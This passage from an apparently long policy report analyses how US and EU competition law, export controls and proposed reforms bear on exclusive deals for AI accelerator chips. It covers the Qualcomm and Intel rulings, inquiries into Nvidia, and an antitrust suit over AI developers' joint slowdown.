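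How easily the parties can end an exclusive arrangement also matters. In *CDC Technologies v. IDEXX* (1998), a judge dismissed a claim about exclusive arrangements with distributors of veterinary blood-testing machines, partly because the arrangements were short and easy to end. A vendor that has borrowed $1 billion from an AI developer would find it much harder to leave.

### FTC v. Qualcomm

Nvidia, Cerebras, OpenAI and Anthropic are all based in California, where federal trial courts must follow a 2020 ruling in favor of the chip designer Qualcomm. The FTC sued Qualcomm in 2017 over how it licensed its patents and sold modem chips, which connect phones to mobile networks. The trial judge ruled for the FTC in 2019, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision in 2020.

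Part of the case concerned a 2013 agreement between Qualcomm and Apple. Qualcomm paid Apple $2.50 for every iPhone with a Qualcomm chip, plus hundreds of millions of dollars if Apple bought at least 100 million chips over two years. If Apple sold devices with another company's modems, it had to pay back much of the money.

The appeals court saw "some merit" in treating this as an exclusive contract but found that it hadn't closed off a substantial share of the market. Intel, the only serious competitor for Apple's business, won it in 2014, and the court saw no sign that the agreement had delayed the switch by more than a year. Apple had also ended its agreements in 2015, two years before the FTC sued, so there was no agreement left for a court to block.

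A vendor that sold six months of exclusive access could use both arguments. If delaying one competitor by a year is too little, delaying several by six months may be too little as well, and the exclusivity would probably end before a trial began. But Apple's agreements bound the buyer, so the ruling doesn't directly cover agreements that bind the seller.

The court also refused to count harm to phone makers, because they were Qualcomm's customers, not its competitors. An AI developer that can't get a chip is also a customer, one the vendor has turned away. Such a developer would have a stronger case if it focused on the market for AI models, where it competes with the developer that got the chip.

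Cotter (2020), in *Two Errors in the Ninth Circuit's Qualcomm Opinion*, argues that the judges misunderstood how Qualcomm's patent licensing affected competition in chips. The judges also said that conduct that isn't anticompetitive under section 1 of the Sherman Act needs no separate analysis under section 2, which Cotter considers inconsistent with the Microsoft ruling. If other courts follow Microsoft, a dominant company's exclusive contracts will face closer scrutiny in Washington, D.C., than in California.

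### A six-month window under these tests

The table applies the tests to a small vendor like Cerebras and to a hypothetical promise by Nvidia to sell Vera Rubin to only one developer.

| Test | Small vendor | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Likely market | All accelerators, or possibly only chips for very fast inference | All accelerators, or possibly only the newest generation |
| Share closed to rivals | About 3% of all accelerators | About 15% at first, rising as Rubin replaces Blackwell |
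| What rivals can still buy | Nearly everything else | Older Nvidia chips, AMD's chips, TPUs and Trainium, if they are available |
| Justification | The developer finances new capacity | Weak, since Nvidia has plenty of money and customers |
| Likely result | Lawful | Probably lawful at first, doubtful later |

The 3% is all 750 MW in OpenAI's contract as a share of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, assuming that Cerebras's systems do as much work per watt as OpenAI's other chips. The 15% is based on the assumptions that Nvidia makes three-quarters of new accelerators and that Vera Rubin accounts for a fifth of Nvidia's sales, roughly as it did in the quarter to October 2026. If Nvidia still makes three-quarters of new accelerators, the share reaches 30% once Rubin makes up 40% of Nvidia's sales. A vendor that wants to stay within the law is therefore safer selling exclusivity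 in the first months after a launch, when it has few chips to withhold.

These results depend heavily on how a court defines the market. If it decided that no other chips could replace very fast inference chips, Cerebras's share would be many times larger. The Vera Rubin tests point toward a broad market, at least for training, because a developer can match a small number of new GPUs with a larger number of old ones. That argument is weaker in a severe shortage, because a rival can't switch to chips that are sold out.

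Section 2 of the Sherman Act would be hard to use against a developer that has no monopoly. It would also apply awkwardly to Nvidia, because a company usually breaks section 2 by excluding its own competitors, and refusing to supply Anthropic would send business to Nvidia's competitors Google and Amazon. But if the favored developer promised in return to buy only from Nvidia, that would shut out AMD and other chip makers, and section 3 of the Clayton Act covers that kind of promise.

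Nvidia probably takes a greater legal risk when it buys up supplies than when it makes deals with AI developers. As a dominant seller, it is reserving packaging, substrates and memory that competing chip designers need. This resembles the FTC's theory of exclusive supply more closely than any known contract with an AI developer does. Nvidia can answer that it paid for new factories and that its suppliers remain free to build more for others.

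The law's main weakness in all these cases is that it is slow. The FTC sued Vyera in January 2020 and won in January 2022. A judge can suspend a contract before trial, but only if the plaintiff shows it is likely to win, which is difficult when the two sides disagree about how to define the market. Triple damages may deter a vendor, but they won't restore the six months a developer has lost.

### European rules

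In the European Union, Article 101 of the main treaty covers agreements between companies, and Article 102 covers abuse by dominant companies. An agreement between a supplier and its customer is usually exempt from Article 101 if the supplier makes no more than 30% of the sales in its market and the customer makes no more than 30% of the purchases. An agreement between Cerebras and OpenAI would probably qualify, unless regulators defined the market narrowly as very fast inference.

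Dominant companies face stricter rules. Regulators once treated a dominant seller's payments for exclusivity as almost automatically illegal. In 2009 the European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion, mainly for giving computer makers rebates if they bought all or nearly all of their processors from it. The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that if a company offers evidence that its rebates couldn't shut out competitors, the Commission must examine factors including how dominant the company is, how much of the market the rebates cover, how long they last and whether an equally efficient rival could survive. In 2022 a lower court rejected the Commission's case on the rebates. It annulled the entire fine because the court couldn't tell how much of it was for Intel's other conduct. The Commission then imposed a new fine of about €376 million for that other conduct, and the Court of Justice upheld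 the 2022 ruling in 2024.

The Commission also fined Qualcomm €997 million in 2018 for its payments to Apple. The General Court annulled the fine in 2022 because the Commission had made procedural mistakes and had overlooked that, for most of the devices in question, Apple had no other chip that met its technical needs. European and American judges both rejected cases about much the same agreements, and both looked for proof that a competitor had actually lost sales.

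Article 102's ban on discrimination would suit an excluded AI developer better. A dominant company may not treat similar customers differently in a way that puts some at a competitive disadvantage. A developer at the back of Nvidia's queue could complain under this rule without proving that any promise existed. It would still have to show that its order was comparable to the favored developer's and that the delay had harmed its ability to compete.

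The Commission can also act faster than an American court usually does. In June 2019 it opened a case about the chip maker Broadcom's exclusive terms for television and internet equipment, and in October it ordered Broadcom to stop applying them while the case continued. The same delay would use up almost four months of a six-month window.

### Inquiries into partnerships and Nvidia

In January 2025, the FTC published the main official study of AI partnerships, which covered Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received some exclusivity and control rights, and the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' computing services. FTC staff warned that such deals could limit other developers' access to chips, make it costly to switch clouds and give the cloud companies sensitive information, but they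 didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. OpenAI and Anthropic have since added other suppliers, which suggests these ties were looser than the staff feared.

The US Justice Department has spent years investigating Nvidia's general practices, and in October 2026 it was also reviewing the company's purchase of Hugging Face (Hess, 2026, *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*). Hugging Face runs the most popular site for sharing open AI models. The department wants to know whether the $12.9 billion deal would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).

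US officials are examining whether Nvidia and Groq deliberately wrote their deal as a license to get around antitrust rules (Kitson (2026), in *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*). A merger of that size would have required them to notify the government and wait before closing. If officials treat the deal as a merger in disguise, dominant vendors will find it harder to absorb a small competitor whose chips developers might have used instead.

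By November, the news site *Semafor* had counted three Justice Department proceedings that could affect Nvidia, including an antitrust investigation (Seyfferth, 2026). In December, UNN's *США проводят расследование в отношении компании Nvidia* (2026) reported that the department was investigating Nvidia's business and partnerships rather than possible crimes, and that Nvidia was willing to cooperate. The press reported in 2024 that investigators were asking whether Nvidia penalized buyers that also used other companies' chips. No published account reports that the department is examining whether Nvidia favors one AI developer over another.

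French and EU regulators began their inquiries earlier. French officials searched Nvidia's local offices in September 2023, and in a 2024 opinion they expressed concern about the industry's dependence on CUDA and about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. The European Commission reportedly asked Nvidia's customers in late 2024 whether the company tied sales of its products together. Neither inquiry is known to have led to a fine.

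China's case against Nvidia shows how a duty to supply can conflict with another country's export controls. When Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, Chinese regulators approved the deal on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms. American export rules later barred many of those sales. In September 2025, China announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the country's antimonopoly law. The announcement came during trade talks with the United States, which suggests that the case was also a bargaining tool.

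### The slowdown lawsuit

Competition law also limits what developers may agree to do together. On September 18, 2026, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the suit focuses on September 12, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his call for a slowdown and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with it. The subscribers say that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

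*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing with one another to slow down, but not to a company that slows down by itself or asks the government for rules. As evidence of earlier coordination, they cite the July statement in which AI company employees described the pressure not to slow down alone.

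The suit looks weak on the known facts. Since 2007, the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that point to an actual agreement, and similar public statements by companies usually aren't enough. American law also protects companies that jointly lobby the government. The plaintiffs would probably need private messages in which the companies made commitments to each other, and they would have to show that models improved more slowly as a result.

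A real agreement to limit training would be far riskier legally, even if its purpose was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that companies can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers that agreed to cap the size of their training runs for safety would be making much the same argument.

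Sharing chips carries less antitrust risk than agreeing to limit their use. Under a federal law on joint research and production, courts have to consider a joint venture's benefits as well as its harms, and partners that notify the government pay only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit. Several developers could probably pool chips to test models for dangerous behavior. But if a developer with exclusive chips offered to share them with any rival that accepted a cap on training, a court could approve the sharing and still find the cap illegal.

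Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover some safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that developers didn't need to wait for one. Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a plan, but a favorable answer doesn't stop private lawsuits like this one. Only Congress could give developers full protection, and President Trump had rejected their calls for regulation.

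### Export controls as exclusive access

Export controls are the largest exclusivity arrangement in the chip industry. Under them, every developer in a permitted country can buy chips that developers elsewhere legally can't, so they affect the race between countries much more than the race between OpenAI and Anthropic. The excluded developers can't challenge these controls under competition law.

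The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules repeatedly. In December 2025, President Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, a Hopper chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue, and officials now review these sales case by case. Blackwell chips still cannot be sold to China.

Much of the later work has gone into closing gaps. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department confirmed that sellers need a license to supply any company whose ultimate parent is in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an 18-month enforcement gap that may have let Chinese firms buy Blackwell chips, although Trump administration officials disputed whether the gap had existed.

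Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department's new rule in November restricts AI chip sales to third-party data centers in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licenses for five more countries. According to Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, the rule was the first policy change after a scandal involving Jensen Huang.

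Congress is close to passing stricter limits. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as good as Blackwell to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). By December 8, the House had added it, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act to the annual defense bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). If the ban began immediately, it would last until at least mid-2028, much longer than any exclusivity window Nvidia is known to have given a developer.

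The export controls have clearly left Chinese developers short of chips, but their effect on Chinese models is less clear, since the best of these are only some months behind the leading models. Critics add that the controls give Huawei a protected home market, which may matter more if Huawei grows.

### Putting American buyers first

A different kind of proposal would give some buyers priority. The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in 2025, would have made chip vendors offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its defense bill that October, but Congress dropped it from the final version in December. It isn't among the three chip bills in the 2026 defense bill.

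The idea survived in weaker form in the Commerce Department's January 2026 terms for H200 exports, which required sellers to certify that American customers had enough supply and that the exports wouldn't take manufacturing capacity away from them. The terms also limited China's total to half of what American customers received.

Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act and said it never deprived American customers in order to serve others. Vendors don't publish their order queues, so no public data can confirm or refute that claim. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which reportedly supported the bill, would have gained the most. The bill ranked buyers by country, not size, so it wouldn't have helped a start-up that couldn't outbid those companies for chips.

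### What governments could change

The simplest reform would limit how long a vendor may agree to exclude other buyers. A six-month cap would not affect most of the exclusivity periods considered here, but it would greatly shorten a clause that lasted as long as OpenAI uses Cerebras's systems. But a small vendor may need to offer more than six months to attract a large loan. Regulators could let the exclusion last until the vendor repays the loan, although the parties would then have a reason to delay repayment.

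In 2021 the FTC invited comments on a possible broader rule against exclusive contracts and payments that substantially cut rivals off from customers, distributors or "suppliers of critical inputs" (quoted in U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2021). The FTC hasn't issued such a rule. A general ban would save years of argument over each contract, but it would also prohibit many contracts that help new companies enter a market.

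Narrower orders exist. Under its settlement, Vyera can't stop ingredient makers from selling to other drug companies, according to the law firm Baker Botts. A similar order could remove a named-competitor clause from a chip contract and leave the rest intact. But it would come only after an investigation, when the chip might already be a generation old.

A rule against discrimination in allocation would cover early delivery as well as written promises, but equal treatment is hard to define. Suppose a vendor has 60,000 chips, two developers each order 50,000, and the rule is to divide the chips in proportion to orders. Each developer gets 30,000. If one of them orders 100,000 instead, it gets 40,000. Both have a reason to inflate their orders, and the vendor can no longer tell how many chips anyone needs. Filling orders by date avoids this problem but favors developers rich enough to order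 early. A regulator could instead audit whether vendors at least follow their own stated rules, such as Nvidia's queue.

Requiring disclosure would be the least burdensome measure. The clause in OpenAI's contract became public only because Cerebras was selling shares. A law could require vendors to report who is excluded, from which products and until when. Companies would object that this reveals their plans to competitors, and publishing every contract's terms might help vendors coordinate. Reporting confidentially to a regulator would avoid most of that harm, but excluded developers still would not know why a vendor had turned them down.

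Governments can also provide computing power. The United States has run a pilot program for researchers since 2024, and the EU plans "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. These help universities and small companies, but Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 alone covers more than twice as many GPUs as each gigafactory would have. A public program to match a frontier developer would cost tens of billions of dollars a year and face the same wait for chips.

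Supporting more suppliers would address the cause of the problem, because exclusivity does little harm when rivals can easily buy comparable hardware. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for American chip factories. Logic dies were not the scarcest part in 2025, so funding packaging, substrates and memory would probably increase the supply of accelerators more than funding another foundry. A government that subsidizes a production line could require it to keep some capacity open to every chip designer. The results would come too late for any period of exclusive access that begins in 2027, and the companies best able to use the subsidies are often already dominant.
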